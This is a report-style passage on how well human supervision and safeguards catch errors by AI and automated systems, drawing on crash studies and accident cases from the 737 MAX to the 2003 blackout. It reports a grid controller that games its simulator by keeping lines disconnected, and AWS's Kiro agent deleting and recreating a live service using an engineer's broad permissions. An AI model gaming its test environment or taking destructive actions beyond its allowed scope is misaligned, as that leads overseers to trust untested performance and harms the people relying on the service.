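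The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied Nissan and BMW cars in 2024 and found no convincing evidence that their partial automation prevents crashes. In the same year the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of 956 reported Tesla crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 59 of the crashes with enough data to examine closely, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those it had been visible for at least ten.

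Five seconds is a long time on the road, and these drivers mostly didn't brake or steer. But NHTSA was looking at crashes, so its data leave out drivers who took over successfully. We can't tell from them how often drivers catch the system's mistakes, and even a system with very good supervisors would produce some crashes like these.

### Why the two sets of figures don't line up

For several reasons, comparing Waymo's 85% with the Insurance Institute's finding does not show that human supervision is worthless.

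Waymo chose where and when its cars drove, mostly on ordinary streets in a few mapped cities, while a driver-assistance system goes wherever its owner drives. If the owner takes over just before a difficult junction, a crash there may count against the human. The comparison groups also differ. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, while the fairest comparison for Autopilot is a similar new car with the system switched off.

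Crash reporting also differs. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with driver assistance, but the threshold is much lower for driverless cars. Some carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner complains, whereas Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically. Even Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag inflates, which NHTSA estimates are only 18% of crashes known to the police. The rule also does not require companies to report mileage, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage data from another source.

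Above all, the machines are different. A Waymo taxi carries more sensors than most private cars and drives from detailed maps, so its crash record reflects a more capable system as well as the absence of a driver. The death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 suggests that a driver behind the wheel doesn't make a weak system safe. But nobody has published a trial of the same driving system on the same roads with and without a supervisor.

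### Can a safeguard replace the supervisor?

Collision warnings come closer to such a trial. Some cars only warn the driver when they are about to hit the vehicle in front, which makes them close to a recommender. Others also brake if the driver doesn't respond to the warning. Cicchino (2017), a study of police-reported crashes for the Insurance Institute, found that warnings alone reduced the rate at which cars hit the vehicle ahead by 27%, while warnings with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. People who buy different cars may drive differently, but the gap is large for two systems that detect the same danger.

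Here the automatic brake is an independent safeguard against the driver's mistakes, and it works well because the task is narrow. Stopping is nearly always a safe response to an imminent collision. But some cars brake hard for no reason, and the car behind may then hit them.

The formula for expected harm shows what share of a less accurate AI's errors a supervisor would have to catch to match a more accurate AI with a fixed safeguard. Suppose the more accurate AI is wrong in 1% of 10,000 decisions and the safeguard blocks 60% of those errors, so 40 take effect. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes 500 errors in the same number of decisions. Its supervisor would have to catch 92% of them to get down to 40, far more than the 20% to 65% that people caught in most of the experiments.

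On present evidence, a highly accurate AI system with good safeguards will often be safer than a mediocre one with a person watching, provided the safeguards block the errors that do the most damage. A limit on each command protects well against the mistake its designer had in mind, but not against a missed power shortage, where the AI issues no command to block. An operator who notices lights flickering might still catch the shortage.

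The accurate system could have a supervisor as well as its safeguards, as Google's does. When the AI is this accurate, a supervisor's wrong overrides can easily do more harm than her correct ones prevent, so letting her switch it off when something looks badly wrong is probably better than requiring her to approve each step.

### Evidence from ordinary days

All of these results come mainly from conditions that the systems encounter often, but road deaths are rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Average drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 deaths over the 56.7 million miles in the Waymo study, so the study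 provides a good deal of evidence about injuries but almost none about deaths.

The cooling trials gave the weakest evidence about the conditions in which mistakes would matter most. Luo and colleagues ran their trial between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI's advantage shrank on hot days with heavy demand. They suggest that the AI has fewer ways to improve performance when equipment is near its maximum capacity. Equipment in that state also has less margin for error, and a record heatwave would push it harder than anything in the trial did.

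The grid contest shows how a system can come to depend on the conditions of its test. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed that the simulator, which knocks out lines at random times, cancels a planned outage if one of the lines it might target in that region is already disconnected. Their controller therefore kept certain lines disconnected. It faced 62 such outages across the 764 weeks, compared with 2,378 when it did not disconnect those lines. On a real grid, a disconnected line would not stop a storm from knocking out others, and the network would have less spare capacity when the storm came. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit depends on the simulator's rule. The test network also has only 186 lines, whereas Lerousseau counts about 10,000 on the French grid.

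Human oversight that works well on ordinary days can also fail when a rare event affects many machines at once. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many confirmation requests that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

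If 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, ten cars that request help at the same time all have an answer within 30 seconds. With 500 cars, the last one waits more than 12 minutes. One taxi that stops when its software is uncertain is a minor nuisance, but hundreds stopping at once can block an ambulance.

How well a good record predicts performance in a rare event depends partly on what protects the system when the AI fails to recognise its situation. A trip switch that disconnects a line at a set current works the same way whatever caused the overload, so tests on ordinary days are a fair guide to it, as long as its sensor works. A confidence filter has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and a remote employee has to be free to answer, so both can work well for years and then fail at the same time.

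## Accident investigations and the severity of uncaught errors

Accident investigators start from an error that nobody stopped and reconstruct what the machine did and what the people around it knew at the time. Their reports are the best source on how an uncaught error becomes severe.

Full investigations take years, so the most detailed ones tend to concern older and simpler machines. Three of the five cases below have full official reports, but only one of those, a death in Tempe, Arizona, involved AI. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2003 blackout involved conventional automation, which is software that follows rules its engineers wrote. They belong here because an AI system can fail in the same ways, by acting on a false reading or by giving no warning. The other two cases involve AI, but the public knows about them only from press reports and, in one case, the company's own account.

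### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines of the 737 MAX were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with MCAS, an automatic flight-control function that Boeing's pilot manual didn't describe. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight and didn't compare its readings with the other's.

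On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with a switch on his control column. The switch stopped MCAS for only five seconds, and then MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times, according to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the plane dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

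The captain had noticed the error and repeatedly corrected its effect, but MCAS made it again every few seconds, so someone had to switch the system off. Two switches between the pilots' seats would have disconnected the motor that moved the tail. But the crew didn't know that MCAS existed, and the bad sensor had also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. A message that the two sensors disagreed might have pointed them to the cause, but a software mistake kept it from working on most MAX planes.

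Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a false MCAS command within about four seconds. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of this left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House of Representatives committee, 2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

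After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots to use the two switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, well before their plane crashed, but it was already flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They apparently reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributes the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power while the speed built up.

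Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and pushes the plane's nose down only once each time they both show a high angle. The force is also limited so that pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

### The blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, used conventional alarm software that alerted its control-room operators when a line went out of service but controlled nothing itself. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003 the alarms stopped working, and nothing on the operators' screens showed it. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) reconstructed the afternoon in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*.

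Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines disconnected after sagging into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, while the operators, who had received no alarm, did nothing. At 16:05:57 another important line, Sammis–Star, disconnected under the extra load. The failure then spread faster than anyone could respond, and by 16:13 about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power.

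The operators therefore had an hour after the first line failed, which is a long time compared with most cases of this kind. Other people had information that could have helped them. The company's computer staff knew that the alarm servers had crashed and restarted them at 15:08, but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. Staff at neighbouring companies phoned about odd readings, but the operators put more trust in their own screens, which showed no alarms. The regional coordinator had a separate program that estimated the state of the network. It was useless for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had switched off its automatic updates to fix a data problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

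The Task Force concluded that the operators could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much, which shows how much worse a missed shortage can be than a deliberate disconnection. In the invented year at the start, the operators' check stopped being worthwhile once a miss was 40 times as bad as a needless disconnection.

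Most customers had power again within a day or two, but parts of the United States waited four days and Ontario rationed power for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates that the outage cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. This system was AI, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the last seconds:

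| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changed the classification repeatedly, among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, and waited |
| 0.2 | It began to slow the car and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The driver took hold of the wheel |

Each time the system changed the classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had added the one-second wait because the system raised too many false alarms, and braking hard for each one would also have been dangerous. At about 43 miles per hour, the car covered 19 metres during that second. Braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact might not have stopped the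 car in time, but the car would have hit her at a much lower speed.

The system was designed to rely on the driver in emergencies, but she was watching a video on her phone, and it alerted her a fifth of a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier and rarely checked whether its drivers were watching the road. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

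The car also had an independent safeguard, Volvo's own automatic brake, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the brake working. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The problem goes beyond one careless employee. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had tried the company's Autopilot in 2016. He had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls, which he admitted was "not a recommended use".

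### Kiro and the Amazon Web Services interruption

Kiro is an AI agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that writes code and can change live systems. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it make changes to Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their cloud spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the whole environment, and that the service was down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

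By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, so it starts out as a recommender. But it worked with the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than they should have been. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such a change, but in this case the engineer didn't need anyone's approval. Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* mentions a possible reason engineers were using the tool this way: Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for programming at least once a week, and tracked the figures.

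Amazon rejects the Financial Times' interpretation. It attributes the interruption to "user error", meaning misconfigured access controls, and says any other tool or a manual command could have caused the same problem. It also says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. (Clubic reports two Chinese regions, but Amazon's figure is more likely to be right.) The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon called the claim that this second outage affected AWS "entirely false".

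The two accounts of the December event can be reconciled, because the newspaper's sources describe the error and Amazon describes why it went uncaught. Deleting a live service was a bad choice, whether a person or the AI made it, and the permissions allowed it to take effect. AWS later made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw some value in a human check.

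Amazon gave a similar explanation for later outages of its shopping site. It said that only one involved AI tools, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

An AI system with no control over equipment can still start a military operation if enough people believe its output. In September 2026, CNN reported that this had nearly happened during the war with Iran that spring. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intelligence, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format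 the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

The analyst was the first person who could have caught the error. It was harder to catch afterward because the document looked like any other intelligence report and commanders treated it as one. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. He quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says bad officers always failed to question where their data came from, but AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

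The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that US Central Command didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. Keating notes that nobody has explained how officials discovered the mistake. The military has a working safeguard if a routine review found it, but was lucky if one official happened to be suspicious. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives some reason to fear it was luck, since CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they select targets.

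### The five cases side by side

| Case | Control authority | Intervention window | People affected | Duration | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 (conventional) | Moved the tail without approval; pilots could counter it | Seconds for each push, minutes in all | 346 dead | Permanent; regulators grounded the fleet for about 20 months | None |
| Blackout, 2003 (conventional) | None; it only informed operators | About an hour after the first line failed | About 50 million without power | Hours to four days, longer in Ontario | Power returned; the deaths and most of the losses were permanent |
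| Tempe, 2018 (AI) | Drove the car; the driver could take over | 5.6 seconds from first detection, 0.2 from the alert | 1 dead | Permanent | None |
| Kiro, 2025 (AI) | Changed a live service with an engineer's permissions | Unpublished | Users of one service in part of China, number unpublished | 13 hours | Service restored |
| Chinese ship, 2026 (AI) | None; it advised an analyst | Unpublished; still open when aircraft were in the air | No reported casualties | Ended before boarding | Operation called off |

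In this table, a system's control authority is a poor guide to the severity of its errors. The alarm software couldn't operate any switches, yet its failure to raise alarms affected far more people than any of the other errors. Kiro could delete an entire environment, but that environment was a billing tool. The military standard MIL-STD-882E would rank the MAX crashes, the Tempe crash and the blackout all as catastrophic, although they affected vastly different numbers of people.

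Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, such as the operators' inaction in the blackout, from errors of commission, such as acting on the false report about the ship. A company that adopts a recommender tends to think about errors of commission, because its approval button lets a person reject a wrong proposal, but such a button would not have helped FirstEnergy's operators, whose error was inaction.

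These five cases can help explain why some errors do so much damage. They can't show which kind of error is worse on average, because they were chosen for being well known.

### Speed

Automatic systems can act too fast for people to intervene. In the 2003 blackout, this mattered only at the end, after operators had had an hour to act. The Sammis–Star line had no short circuit, but its protective device treated the combination of heavy current and low voltage as one and disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Similar devices then did the same across the region, each following its settings, and together they spread the blackout. They also protected the lines and power stations from damage, which is a large part of why most people had electricity again within days rather than months.

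Fast automatic devices therefore tend to turn a slow human failure into a sudden one. If a control room used AI to run its lines closer to their limits, its operators would have less of that first hour to notice a mistake.

Speed affects advice differently, because it raises the number of proposals people must judge. Keating reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds, with the help of a command system called Maven. One strike hit a primary school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, probably because of outdated data in the system. Investigators and reporters haven't settled how much Maven contributed, but at that rate only a large staff doing nothing else could check the age of the data behind each target. The supplier, Palantir, has since changed the software to recheck its underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation.

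### Links between services

Power failures quickly disrupt other services. In the 2003 blackout, Cleveland's water pumps stopped because they had no backup supply, and several cities told residents to boil their water. Trains stopped in New York with passengers on board, and mobile-phone masts stopped working as their batteries ran down. The loss of water and telephones made the blackout much harder for people who might have managed an evening without light.

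Links between systems also make an outage last longer than the fault that caused it. On 20 October 2025, an AWS failure far larger than the Kiro interruption took services such as Snapchat offline. Conventional automation had deleted the internet address of a major database service in Virginia. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but the system that starts new virtual computers depended on the database and had built up a backlog it couldn't clear. Normal service didn't return until the afternoon. Clubic reports that the outage lasted 15 hours in total.

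Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, define "cross-system cascade risk" as the possibility that a local failure or wrong decision involving AI spreads to other infrastructure. They argue that AI can add links that don't appear on a map of pipes and cables. For example, a water company and a railway may share no equipment but buy demand forecasts from the same supplier. The review is mostly about attacks, but an accidental error in the forecasts would spread through the same link.

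An AI system can also depend on the service it helps to restore. If a grid company uses an AI model in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power, a blackout that cuts off the data centre or the telephone network leaves the operators without the plan when they need it most. They then have to plan the restoration themselves, which they may not have done for years.

### Many copies of one model

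Suppose 100 electricity companies each use a demand model that fails badly on one day in ten years. If the models are different and fail independently, there are about ten failures a year, nearly always at one company at a time, and its neighbours can send it power. If all 100 companies use the same model, and it fails in weather that affects them all at once, there are still ten failures a year on average, but all 100 happen on one day each decade, when no neighbour has power to spare.

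The formula for expected harm gives the same result for both arrangements if the loss from each failure, L, is fixed. But in an interconnected network, L rises with the number of failures that happen together, so the shared model does more harm at the same error rate.

Boeing's MCAS was a shared program of this sort. After the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, estimated that the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't change it. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared the change, and a second MAX crashed less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded every MAX in the world. That was the right decision, but it also shows how one fault can remove an entire fleet from service.

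A clear example of an uncaught error is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers in July 2024. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then the affected computers couldn't start. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, and some airlines took days to recover. This was an ordinary software fault, but an update to a widely used AI model could reach as many customers as quickly.

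One advantage of copies is that the same error turns up in many places, so somebody can notice the pattern, but this doesn't always help. Kahn and colleagues describe how the British Post Office's accounting system, which was faulty but not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were stealing than that the program was wrong.

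### Has an AI error caused a large outage?

As of early December 2026, no published investigation appears to have traced a large infrastructure outage to an AI model's error. A bad update caused the CrowdStrike failure, and a timing fault in conventional automation caused the AWS failure of October 2025. European grid experts traced the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to voltages that rose out of control. The clearest case of an AI agent taking down a cloud service, the Kiro interruption, was small.

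A series of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 disrupted organisations including Microsoft, airlines, banks and the US National Security Agency, and many people suspected AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* reports that officials ruled out hostile governments and criminal hackers, and that the cause seems to have been hurried repairs to security flaws that AI had found. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* says instead that the outages don't seem to have a single cause, and that some were routine faults, while those at the banks and the National Security Agency followed a rapid series of patches.

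The Cato Institute campaigns against regulation and uses the episode to argue against it, but its account of the facts is consistent with the other one. If both accounts are right, the AI was correct about the flaws, and the trouble came from how quickly people had to act on a large number of correct warnings. An error rate doesn't include this problem with using AI in infrastructure. The explanation could still change, because the Council on Foreign Relations says AI is also providing patches. If investigators find that a faulty AI-written patch took down a bank's systems, that would be an AI error in the ordinary sense.

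The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. AI in power-grid control rooms still mostly advises operators, so it has had few chances to cause a blackout by itself. When an AI's recommendation contributes to an accident, the log may contain only the operator's button press, and investigators may classify the event as human error. Companies also have reasons to prefer that explanation, as the argument over Kiro shows.

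The consultancy Gartner (2026) expects misconfigured AI to shut down critical infrastructure in at least one G20 country by 2028. In its example, which closely resembles the imaginary electricity company's faulty model, a badly configured program mistakes ordinary demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. Gartner names a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update script and a misplaced decimal point as possible causes.

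This forecast comes from Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice to the companies it is warning. Its announcement gives no probability and doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at the date or how large a shutdown would count. "Misconfigured AI" is also a broad term. Amazon blames the Kiro interruption on misconfigured access controls, not AI, but Gartner could reasonably say that a larger event of the same kind fulfilled its prediction. The scenario is plausible, but the forecast adds little evidence that it will happen by 2028.

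Gartner's recommendations are more useful. It wants every such system to have an override that only authorised operators can use, a full simulation of the infrastructure for testing changes, and constant monitoring with a way to undo changes to the AI. Testing changes first and being able to undo them would help with faults like CrowdStrike's. An override helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Throughout that hour, FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers but did not know they needed to.

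### The Carnegie report

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) makes the most substantial recent argument for acting before a disaster. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published the report in December. Its three writers fear that infrastructure companies are repeating with AI what utilities did with the internet in the 1990s, when they began connecting their equipment to it and created security problems they have struggled with ever since. The writers see more at stake with AI, because a failed model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility can leave people without power or water.

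They argue first that energy, transport and communications companies increasingly rely on AI for their core operations, while AI relies on electricity, water and telecommunications. A handful of companies supply much of this AI, a kind of concentration the same researchers had identified as a danger in cloud computing in 2024. As AI gradually replaces staff, people have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse a decision. Once companies have rebuilt their operations around AI, correcting a bad design becomes difficult and extremely expensive.

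As a remedy, Pendleton and colleagues propose that federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations act now to apply established practices for bringing advanced technology into critical systems. The aim is resilience, the ability of a service to withstand a failure and recover from it. They argue that current investment in AI is large enough to cover the cost of these measures. If the work were delayed, companies would have to pay to change systems they already depend on.

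Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", a pattern that would put much of this into practice. An infrastructure company limits what the AI may do and how far a mistake can spread by giving it narrow permissions, isolating it from other systems, keeping a way to undo its changes, and requiring human approval for some actions. Narrow permissions would probably have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, even if no colleague had checked.

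Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the RAND research institute, makes an economic argument against the objection that such measures slow down useful technology. The argument is based on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. If AI accidents are going to recur, a country's gain from AI is the benefits minus the losses from accidents, so a country that handles accidents well can overtake one that developed the technology first. Jackson uses hypothetical scenarios, so the paper shows that this could happen but not how likely it is.

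The Carnegie argument is most persuasive about lost skills and the cost of late changes, where it agrees with Bainbridge's observations about industrial plants. Its claim that AI is already becoming essential to running the grid is less convincing, because operators could still do without today's tools. But that also supports the point about late changes, since a grid company can test its operators and maintain their manual skills far more cheaply now than after it has stopped employing enough of them.

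### Why accident reports can't give a catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors the system made. Accident reports cover only uncaught errors, and usually only the worst of them. Suppose the AI in one control room makes 1,000 dangerous errors and its operators catch 990. In another, the AI makes 20 and the operators catch 10. Investigators would find 10 accidents in each, although the catch rates are 99% and 50%.

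On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same plane with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down in the same way. The captain, who had a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, used the two switches to disconnect the motor, and the crew flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. But their entry in the maintenance log didn't mention the switches or the continuous stall warning, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how serious the fault was. The public knows that the first crew caught the error only because the plane crashed the next day.

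Other successful catches became public in equally odd ways. The military's near miss with the Chinese ship became public because four people talked to a journalist. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of American missiles was false, became known only in the 1990s. For each of these catches, there may be anywhere from a few to a thousand that nobody recorded.

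Wrong overrides are missing from the record for the same reason. Kahn and colleagues cite the US Navy's Aegis combat system as a case in which bias against automation caused harm. In the best-known Aegis accident, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Most wrong overrides do much less damage, so nobody investigates them. For example, an operator who rejects a good suggestion from a cooling system wastes some electricity.

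Accident reports also make the average uncaught error look more severe than it is, because investigators choose the severe ones. If 1,000 errors get through in a year and five kill or injure someone, the files will contain those five. An engineer who took L from the files would overestimate the harm from a typical error, though perhaps not the harm from the errors that matter most.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the Tempe crash. That conclusion, reached in hindsight, is about what was physically possible. It doesn't show what share of drivers would still be attentive after hours in a car that had been driving itself without trouble.

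Aviation has partly filled the gap by collecting reports of mistakes that didn't lead to accidents. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot has reported it. The reports include many errors that somebody caught in time. A similar scheme for control rooms would reveal kinds of AI mistake that never reach an investigator. But reporting is voluntary, and a pilot who catches the same small error every day is unlikely to report it each time. NASA warns readers not to use the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is.
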